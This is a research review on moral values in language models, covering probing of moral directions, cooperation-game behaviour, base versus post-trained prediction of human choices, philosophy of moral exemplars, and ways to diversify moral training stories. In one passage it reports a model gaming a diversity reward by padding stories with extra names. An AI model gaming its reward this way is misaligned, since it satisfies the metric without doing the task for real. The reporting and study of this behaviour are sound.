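Across the two studies, ten models rated the same case of whistleblowing, and Wu and Shi could examine the internal activity of only one of them. Whistleblowing is an unusual good deed because it gets somebody else into trouble, so spite is an obvious motive to suspect. People might be much less suspicious of someone who returns a wallet or visits a sick aunt, so the gap between people and models could be smaller for such deeds.

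### Moral directions before and after post-training

The whistleblower study provides little evidence about which stage of training makes models so charitable. Wu and Shi tested Gemma's base version, but its ratings covered too narrow a range for the comparison they had planned. Their finding that the base version had no stronger signal for spite is based on two layers. The probes for self-interest and concern for others failed the quality checks at every layer, so the study can't show whether post-training made the model more charitable.

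Yu and colleagues made a broader comparison of seven base models and the assistants made from them. They built a direction for each moral foundation from about 200 short scenarios, most of them written by GPT-5 mini. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a foundation scored higher on its direction than posts without moral content.

In every base model, posts about each of the five moral foundations tended to score higher than non-moral posts, though the scores overlapped a great deal. The difference was clearest for authority. In a typical base model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The difference was smallest for loyalty, at 56%.

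Yu and colleagues found that moral and non-moral posts were separated by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations in the base models. The table shows how post-training changed this separation.

| Model | Change in separation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rose by 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity rose by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five fell, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No change above 0.14 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3 30B | Milder changes, mostly falls |

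In some layers, posts about a moral foundation scored lower on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did. Post-training cut the share of such layers from 33% to 4% in the smaller Llama model and from 25% to 3% in the larger one.

Post-training also changed how strongly these directions affected answers. After post-training, steering of the same relative strength moved questionnaire answers about three and a half times as far in Llama 8B and about 20 times as far in Mistral, but only a quarter to half as far in the four Qwen pairs.

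The moral foundations that weaken after post-training differ between model families, so how post-training affects a model's moral range seems to depend on each developer's methods. The sharper direction for care in Llama would at least fit models' heavy use of care when they explain their judgments.

The directions for loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, including the base models, so some blurring is present before post-training. A model that barely separates the two may have trouble with someone who stands by a friend against an employer. Yu and colleagues suggest that both stages of training reward compliance, which could draw these foundations together.

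Directions like these may also be less specific to morality than their names suggest. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) compared models' verdicts on morality with their verdicts on manners, prudence, taste and evidence. In 14 models, the components with the most influence on moral verdicts had nearly the same influence on the other verdicts. Many features that had looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

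The models could still tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard a case involved, the models' most probable answer matched the human annotators' 81 to 92% of the time. But the shared components add to the concern that stories whose heroes are always polite won't teach a model to distinguish goodness from good manners. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing moral scenarios with breaches of ordinary social norms.

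### Sharing with people who may not share back

Ordinary decency also depends on how other people behave. In one common experiment, four players each get 20 points per round and decide how much to put into a shared pot. Each player then receives 0.4 points for every point in the pot. If all four put in everything, each finishes the round with 32 points. If one player keeps his 20 points while the others put in all of theirs, he finishes with 44 and the others finish with 24 each.

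People usually put in about half of their points in the first round and about 15% by the tenth. Many are conditional cooperators, who give as long as others do. Contributions will decline even if people give only slightly less than others did the round before. If everyone gives seven eighths of the previous round's average, contributions fall from 50% to 15% by the tenth round.

Conditional cooperation is a good test of ordinary decency because it lies between selfishness and unconditional generosity. Many people trust strangers at first, do their share while others do theirs, and hold back when they feel used. A nurse might cover her colleagues' shifts until she notices that nobody covers hers. Morality tales rarely show this behaviour, because their heroes give regardless of what others do and are rewarded in the end. A model also can't pass the test by repeating a principle, since the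 right prediction depends on what the other people have done.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had small open models play this game, with each group made up of copies of one model. Eight of the 11 models with enough data were within ten percentage points of the human level in the first round, but none were in the tenth. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start, three gave the same, and one gave less. The table shows average contributions as a share of each player's points.

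| Players | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simple program for conditional cooperation | 48% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15% | 0% |

In another version, players could pay to take points away from others. This option raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. Contributions generally fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

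The rising contributions don't prove that the models lack conditional cooperation. When four copies of a generous model play together, they all contribute, so even a conditional cooperator would have no reason to stop. A better test would pair each model with a scripted player that gives nothing. Bin Tareaf used a similar method in a bargaining game, making each model a fixed series of offers and giving it 40 points for refusing. Only one of the 12 models refused the offers below 40 and accepted the rest.

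Trivial details could also change the models' choices. In a different cooperation game, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The models are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, and the human results come mostly from university participants in Western countries.

Another problem is that the models were choosing for themselves, not predicting what people would do. A model could give away every point and still correctly predict that most people wouldn't. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models separately what is right, what a person would do and what the model itself would decide. In tests of several post-trained OLMo models, the type of post-training and model size affected the balance between judgments of what is right and predictions of what people do.

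### Does post-training cause the difference?

The rival explanation is that post-training, rather than pretraining text, narrows models' picture of people. The best test of this has models predict real human choices. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did this with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, then recorded the probability it assigned to each option. The games covered bargaining, sales, price negotiation and repeated cooperation, and included 10,050 human decisions.

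The base model's predictions matched people's choices more closely in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But in three of the four types of game, its advantage appeared only after the first round. The table shows how many comparisons each kind of model won.

| Game | Round 1: base | Round 1: post-trained | Later rounds: base | Later rounds: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
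| Price negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
| Sales | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

Bin Tareaf's players also resembled people at first but became less like them later. In Shapira and colleagues' study, post-trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries and behaviour in one-off games, where they won 57 of 71 comparisons. Post-training therefore hadn't made them worse at prediction across the board. Shapira and colleagues argue that it shifts predictions towards the behaviour people approve of. This helps when people act as the textbook recommends, but not when they bluff, retaliate or lose patience.

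This strongly supports the rival explanation. The base models had learned enough about retaliation and lost trust to predict people fairly well, and post-training made them worse at it, much as it removes conflict from their stories. Any morality tales in the models' training data had not erased that knowledge. However, the two models in each pair shared the same pretraining, so the study can't show what would happen if a corpus contained many more tales. The people in these games were also playing against language models, usually without knowing it, and might have behaved differently with other people.

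Comparisons of this kind can go wrong because base models continue plain text, while assistants use a chat format. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measured the gap between how OLMo 3 judges a choice and how it acts. When the scenario contained no temptation, the gap for an early post-trained version was −0.019 in plain text and 0.033 in the chat format, so changing the format alone reversed its sign.

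Shapira and colleagues checked whether formatting explained the base models' advantage. Base models won about five times as often as post-trained ones when both were given plain text, and the ratio was slightly higher when both used the chat format. In bargaining and negotiation, base models also won 105 of 108 comparisons when the models were prompted to predict what a human would do. Formatting can't explain an advantage this large and consistent.

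Post-training doesn't shift every model's social values in the same direction, though. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models balance personal preferences against cultural norms. Instruction training moved Llama towards allowing personal preferences and Qwen slightly the same way, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norms. These differences, along with the mixed results for moral foundations, make it risky to generalise from one developer's assistant.

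For now, post-training better explains models' trouble with reciprocity. The evidence on motives is less clear. Gemma's ratings for duty and concern exceeded its internal readings, as one would expect if post-training had taught it to give kind answers, but Wu and Shi couldn't establish the source of the excess. The weak signal for spite may already be present after pretraining.

The two causes may also be hard to separate. Many developers use a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models keep some of the value biases of the models they are built from, although enough data on human preferences can narrow the differences.

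Morality tales could therefore influence an assistant indirectly. If they gave a base model a slight leaning towards selfless, tidy answers, a reward model built on it might score such answers a little higher, and post-training could greatly amplify that small advantage. Researchers comparing the base model with the assistant would then attribute most of the leaning to post-training, even though it began with the tales. To detect this, they could build one reward model on a base model trained with the tales and another on a base model trained without them, then use each to post-train a copy of the same third model.

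## How moral examples could be chosen and varied

Two works of moral philosophy can help a developer choose examples that give a model a broader picture of goodness. One explains why perfect virtue is a poor ideal for a whole life, and the other describes how people learn what goodness is from those they admire.

### Saints and other admirable people

In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argues that such a life would lack much of what makes a life good. Somebody who spends every free hour feeding the hungry has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or practise tennis. Some attractive qualities also conflict with saintliness itself. A sarcastic wit requires some resignation about people's faults, but a saint has to look for the best in everyone. A saint is therefore likely to be very nice but humourless or bland.

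Wolf accepts that a saint would be morally better than the rest of us, but argues that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". Wolf also doubts that any small set of ideals could cover all the good ways to live. The waitress Maria is close to a saint, since we learn almost nothing about her except that she gives. A collection made up of stories about characters like her would leave out good people who lose their temper, have hobbies or take an evening off.

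Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are rarely bland. Figures like Gandhi offended people by being "very, very truthful instead of very, very nice". Albert Schweitzer kept a piano during his humanitarian work in Africa, and played it even before he realised that this would help him raise money. He could probably have spent the time on something morally worthier, but Adams doesn't think this makes him any less of a saint. Adams thinks Wolf wrongly assumes that a perfect person must make every act as good as possible. If Adams is right, extraordinary people belong in the collection, but the accounts of them should be detailed enough to include personal interests like Schweitzer's piano playing.

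Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, argues that people can learn what goodness is without a definition. Long before anyone knew gold's atomic structure, people could identify it by pointing to samples and calling anything of the same kind "gold". Similarly, "good persons are persons like that", where "that" refers to people we still admire after reflection. Stories about these people serve as observations, which may reveal a trait that all good people share or several ways of being good.

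The choice of samples therefore matters. Someone who had seen only gold rings might think all gold is round, and a model whose training data includes only gentle, generous heroes could similarly learn to associate goodness only with people who are gentle and generous.

Zagzebski adds that learners often do better to imitate people only somewhat better than themselves. Grigoletto (2018) also sees problems in treating heroes and saints as people to emulate. Both are reasons to include examples of ordinary decency, such as Paul's late apology about the contract.

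Kotsonis (2020), in *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism*, objects that people learn from their society whom to admire. In classical Athens, a student of the sophists would have looked up to the strong and seen nothing to emulate in an artisan. Many Germans admired Hitler. Zagzebski answers that reflective people can compare their admiration for one person with their admiration for others and with the reactions of people they trust. Kotsonis finds this too optimistic, because a society's norms also shape how its members reflect. If so, a collection of one community's heroes will have that community's blind spots, however carefully its members choose them.

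### A grid of good acts

These arguments and the earlier findings about synthetic stories suggest seven things to vary.

| What to vary | Formulaic tale | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the act | A dramatic gift or rescue | Small, ordinary acts |
| Motives | Pure kindness | Duty mixed with guilt, pride or irritation |
| Cost | Large but soon repaid | No cost, a small cost or a lasting loss |
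| Result for the person | Reward and praise | No reward, or trouble |
| Disagreement | All good people agree | Decent people who disagree about what is right |
| Tradition | One culture's kind of hero | People whom other cultures and periods admire |
| Lesson | The narrator states it | The reader has to work it out |

A story that leaves out the lesson can still include reasons, since a character can explain her choice without the narrator saying she was right. Training on good conduct was more effective in several experiments when it included reasons.

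A grid makes it easier to see which kinds of story are missing. This one uses only the size of the act, the motives and the result.

| Act and motive | Reward | No reward | Trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large act, pure motive | Maria feeds a stranger and gets a diner | A man donates a kidney and never hears from the recipient | An engineer reports a fault and can't find work afterwards |
| Large act, mixed motives | A doctor reports a colleague he dislikes and is promoted | A son nurses his father, partly to avoid his sister's contempt | A woman pays her brother's debts, partly from pride, and loses her flat |
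| Small act, pure motive | A boy returns a purse and gets five pounds | A tenant salts the shared steps before anyone is up | A clerk reports that he was overpaid and has to give the money back |
| Small act, mixed motives | A man helps a neighbour move, hoping to borrow her van, and she lends it | A woman visits a dull aunt, mostly because she promised | Paul owns up, and his colleague is cold to him for a week |

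Suppose a program turns Maria into a nurse and the diner into a hospital. The story still describes a large act with a pure motive and a reward, so it stays in the same cell. Like the fable template, the program could produce thousands of versions of one plot, and 11 of the 12 cells would still be empty.

A fuller grid could have two options each for size, motive, sacrifice, disagreement and lesson, three for result, and five for tradition, making 480 cells. Ten stories per cell would total 4,800, less than 0.2% of the size of the collection of three million fables.

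Giving every cell the same number of stories would create a different distortion, because people return purses far more often than they donate kidneys. A compromise is to set aside part of the collection for equal coverage and divide the rest according to how common each kind of act is:

share of cell c = ε/K + (1 − ε) f(c)

Here K is the number of cells, ε is the share of stories set aside, and f(c) is the share of everyday good acts that fall in cell c. With 12 cells and ε = 0.24, each cell gets at least 2% of the stories. A kind of act that makes up 40% of everyday good conduct gets 2 + 0.76 × 40 = 32.4%. Nobody appears to have measured f(c), but diary studies could provide rough values.

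### Removing synthetic and repetitive stories

The most obvious way to reduce the number of synthetic tales is to filter text by provenance, meaning its origin. Filtering with the open detector that Visokay and colleagues used is risky outside English. They set it to flag 1% of human text in test collections, but it flagged 28.5% of bilingual web pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. A developer who removed every flagged page would lose more than a quarter of such writing, including some of the variety of traditions the collection needs. The detector also caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English. If a fifth of the pages in a language contained AI text, about 14% of those left after filtering still would.

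A commercial detector from the same developer wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 as AI-written and caught 71% of the non-English AI text, but it charges by the word. Stricter settings can reduce false alarms, but *NormDetect* (2026) reports that they also make trained detectors miss much more AI text. Detectors also work worst on short texts, and morality tales are usually short.

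Filtering pages by date would be easier. Web archives from before 2022 contain very little AI text, so developers could take moral stories from those. But a story's origin doesn't determine its quality, so this filter would keep the sentimental stories that people were already forwarding in 2015 and remove a synthetic story as realistic as Paul's.

A developer can reduce repetition by grouping stories with nearly the same plot and capping the number kept from each group. Suppose a collection of 10,000 stories has 7,000 about disguised benefactors, 2,000 about returned wallets, and five about each of 200 other plots. With a cap of 100 per plot, 1,200 stories remain, and the share about disguised benefactors falls from 70% to about 8%.

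Recognising the same plot in different words is difficult. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, ran a contest for computer systems to decide which of two plot summaries was closer to a third. As in Thennal and Hatzel's comparison, similarity meant theme, course of action and outcome, not names or settings. In the contest's example, Anna loses her purse and Dan returns it. That story is closer to one in which Alex loses a ring and Karen returns it than to one in which Brian finds his own backpack.

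The contest used deliberately hard cases, and even two people agreed on only about 67% of them. Counting shared words gave the right answer 56% of the time, little better than guessing. The best system reached 78%, about as good as a single annotator. Comparing every pair among 800,000 tales would take 320 billion comparisons. A faster method gives each story an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar stories have similar lists, and the best system using this method reached 72%. Near-identical tales should be easier to match than the contest's examples.

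This definition of similarity leaves out motive, so it could also discard useful variety. A man who returns a ring gladly and one who returns it after a week of hoping nobody will ask for it could end up in the same group. Capping also can't fill an empty cell, because it only removes stories.

### Adding human accounts

Human accounts of everyday conflict could fill some of the gaps. Posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where strangers judge one another's conduct, often involve small acts, mixed motives and disagreement. Giving them more weight in training would also expose a model to the wide range of reasons people give.

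The forum has its own biases. Russo and colleagues point out that its users are online, expressive and comfortable sharing their experiences in public. Comments that clear the narrator outnumber those that blame them by more than two to one, perhaps partly because narrators tell their own side. The forum also leaves out conduct that nobody questions. A woman who visits a dull aunt every Sunday has no reason to ask strangers whether she was wrong. Diaries, biographies and oral histories would be better sources for acts like hers.

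Privacy is another problem. Russo and colleagues removed usernames and released only a language model's retellings of the posts, so that readers couldn't trace the originals. A developer who did the same would protect the people involved but would be training on synthetic text again.

Adding moral material needn't make a model worse at other tasks. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026) merged existing moral datasets into one set of instructions and example responses. A model trained on a mixture of this set and general tasks maintained its performance on the general tasks.

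### Generating more varied stories

Developers could also generate stories from the grid by picking a cell and asking a model for a story that fits it. The model may still repeat its usual patterns in whatever the prompt leaves open. Hatzel and colleagues found their first generated stories repetitive, so they added topics such as "love triangle" to the prompts and used a wide range of models. Basing each story on a different human account would leave fewer details to the model.

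Training can weaken those habits. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) tested a training method called DivLM on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained the base models on passages from 150 books. To restore the ability to follow instructions, they then added 60% of the parameter difference between the original assistant and the original base model.

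Next, they used reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories written from the same prompt. Stories earned a bonus for making the group's mix of genres, tones and styles more even and for not reusing names from the other stories. To be eligible for this bonus, a story had to pass at least two of three quality checks: following the prompt, avoiding comments to the user, and being complete.

DivLM raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average over other training methods, and by much more over the original assistants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average diversity reward rose from 0.38 to 0.71 for Llama and from 0.43 to 0.61 for Gemma. Ten Llama stories from one prompt covered about two of nine genres before the training and between three and four afterwards. The average difference in meaning between Llama's stories rose from 42% to 76% of the human level.

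None of the four dimensions concerns moral content, so a comic story set in space and a sombre one set in Victorian London can both end with a disguised owner handing over the keys. The completeness check also requires a clear resolution, which could discourage open endings.

Developers could adapt DivLM to reward stories that fall in different cells of the grid, but a model might find shortcuts. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded variety in names without a limit, the model put more names in its stories, using 62 different names per group instead of 28.

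Russo and colleagues developed Dynamic Moral Profiling, which varies the moral reasons themselves and requires no training. It uses their counts of the values people cited, overall and by topic. For each answer, a program draws a few values at random, favoring common ones, and gives each a weight. The model is then prompted to judge the dilemma by these values, so one answer might rest mainly on honesty and the next on convenience.

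The method reduced the average gap between models and people in the share of "acceptable" verdicts to 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best of the other methods. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Value entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 for people, and the ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations brought no improvement, which suggests that a grid with very broad categories might not help much either.

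Some of the added variety comes directly from the prompt, which tells the model which values to use. Russo and colleagues also built the profiles from the same human answers they used to score the results, so the method may work less well on new material. The method changes a model's answers but not its training data, and a user who asks only once still gets an answer based on a single profile. But developers could use the same procedure to generate stories, sampling the values at stake by how often they appear in human answers instead of letting the model choose.

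### Whether variety weakens good norms

More variety could do harm. If honest characters often lose out, a model might learn that honesty is foolish, and stories about mixed motives might teach it to make excuses. Some of the earlier experiments support this concern. Replacing just 2% of the training examples made a model abandon the charter it had learned, and models held to their values better when those values were similar.

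Much depends on which parts of the stories vary. The contrary examples in the charter experiment showed the assistant doing the wrong thing, whereas Paul owns up in his story, and only his motives and the result are untidy. A collection can vary why people act, what they lose by it and what happens afterward while keeping the central act decent. Stories without rewards make honesty look less beneficial, but a model trained mostly on stories where honesty is rewarded may be less prepared for cases where it isn't.

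DivLM's rule for combining quality and variety could also help. If Q is a story's quality score, D its diversity score and τ the minimum quality, the reward is

- Q if Q is below τ
- Q + D otherwise

A rival method shows why the minimum matters. Its stories scored nearly as high as DivLM's for diversity in the automatic tests, but only 1.7% of them were complete. Human readers rated their quality 1.8 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for DivLM's.

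A minimum standard for moral stories could be that readers from different backgrounds recognise the central act as decent. Human verdicts like those on the forum would show where disagreement is reasonable. If people split evenly over whether a son should lend his father money again, the collection should include decent characters who lend it and others who refuse. It doesn't need stories defending acts that nearly everyone condemns. Cruel characters can still appear, since the research on toxic text suggests that models benefit from learning about bad conduct.

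A minimum based on agreement can also exclude people who are ahead of their time. In a society that accepted slavery, it might have ruled out stories about people who helped slaves escape. Zagzebski notes that the people a society admires can change after a moral revolution, such as the one in attitudes to race. The collection therefore needs to include some dissenters and their reasons.

### Who chooses the examples

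When developers choose a quality filter, they already influence which moral examples a model sees, even if they never discuss morality. Choosing examples deliberately would make this influence more visible and perhaps stronger. In a passage that Kotsonis quotes, Zagzebski acknowledges that political, religious and educational authorities and the media can control the stories people hear. AI companies could now have similar control over the stories models learn from.

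In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) suggest a method that needs no human labels. It searches a base model's own answers for a consistent set of moral judgements. Models trained on these judgements did at least as well as models trained on human ones. But the method relies on what the base model learned in pretraining, so if synthetic tales have already narrowed the model's picture of goodness, the judgements could be narrow too.

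Developers could also ask several communities to nominate examples and comment on one another's choices. Zagzebski thinks people can usually understand why another culture admires someone, and can often see what that person lacks. Each community would still have the biases Kotsonis describes, but their biases wouldn't all be the same. Developers could also publish the grid, the share of stories in each cell and a sample of the stories, so that outsiders could look for gaps. For example, someone who has spent years paying a cousin's school fees might notice that no story shows this kind of help.
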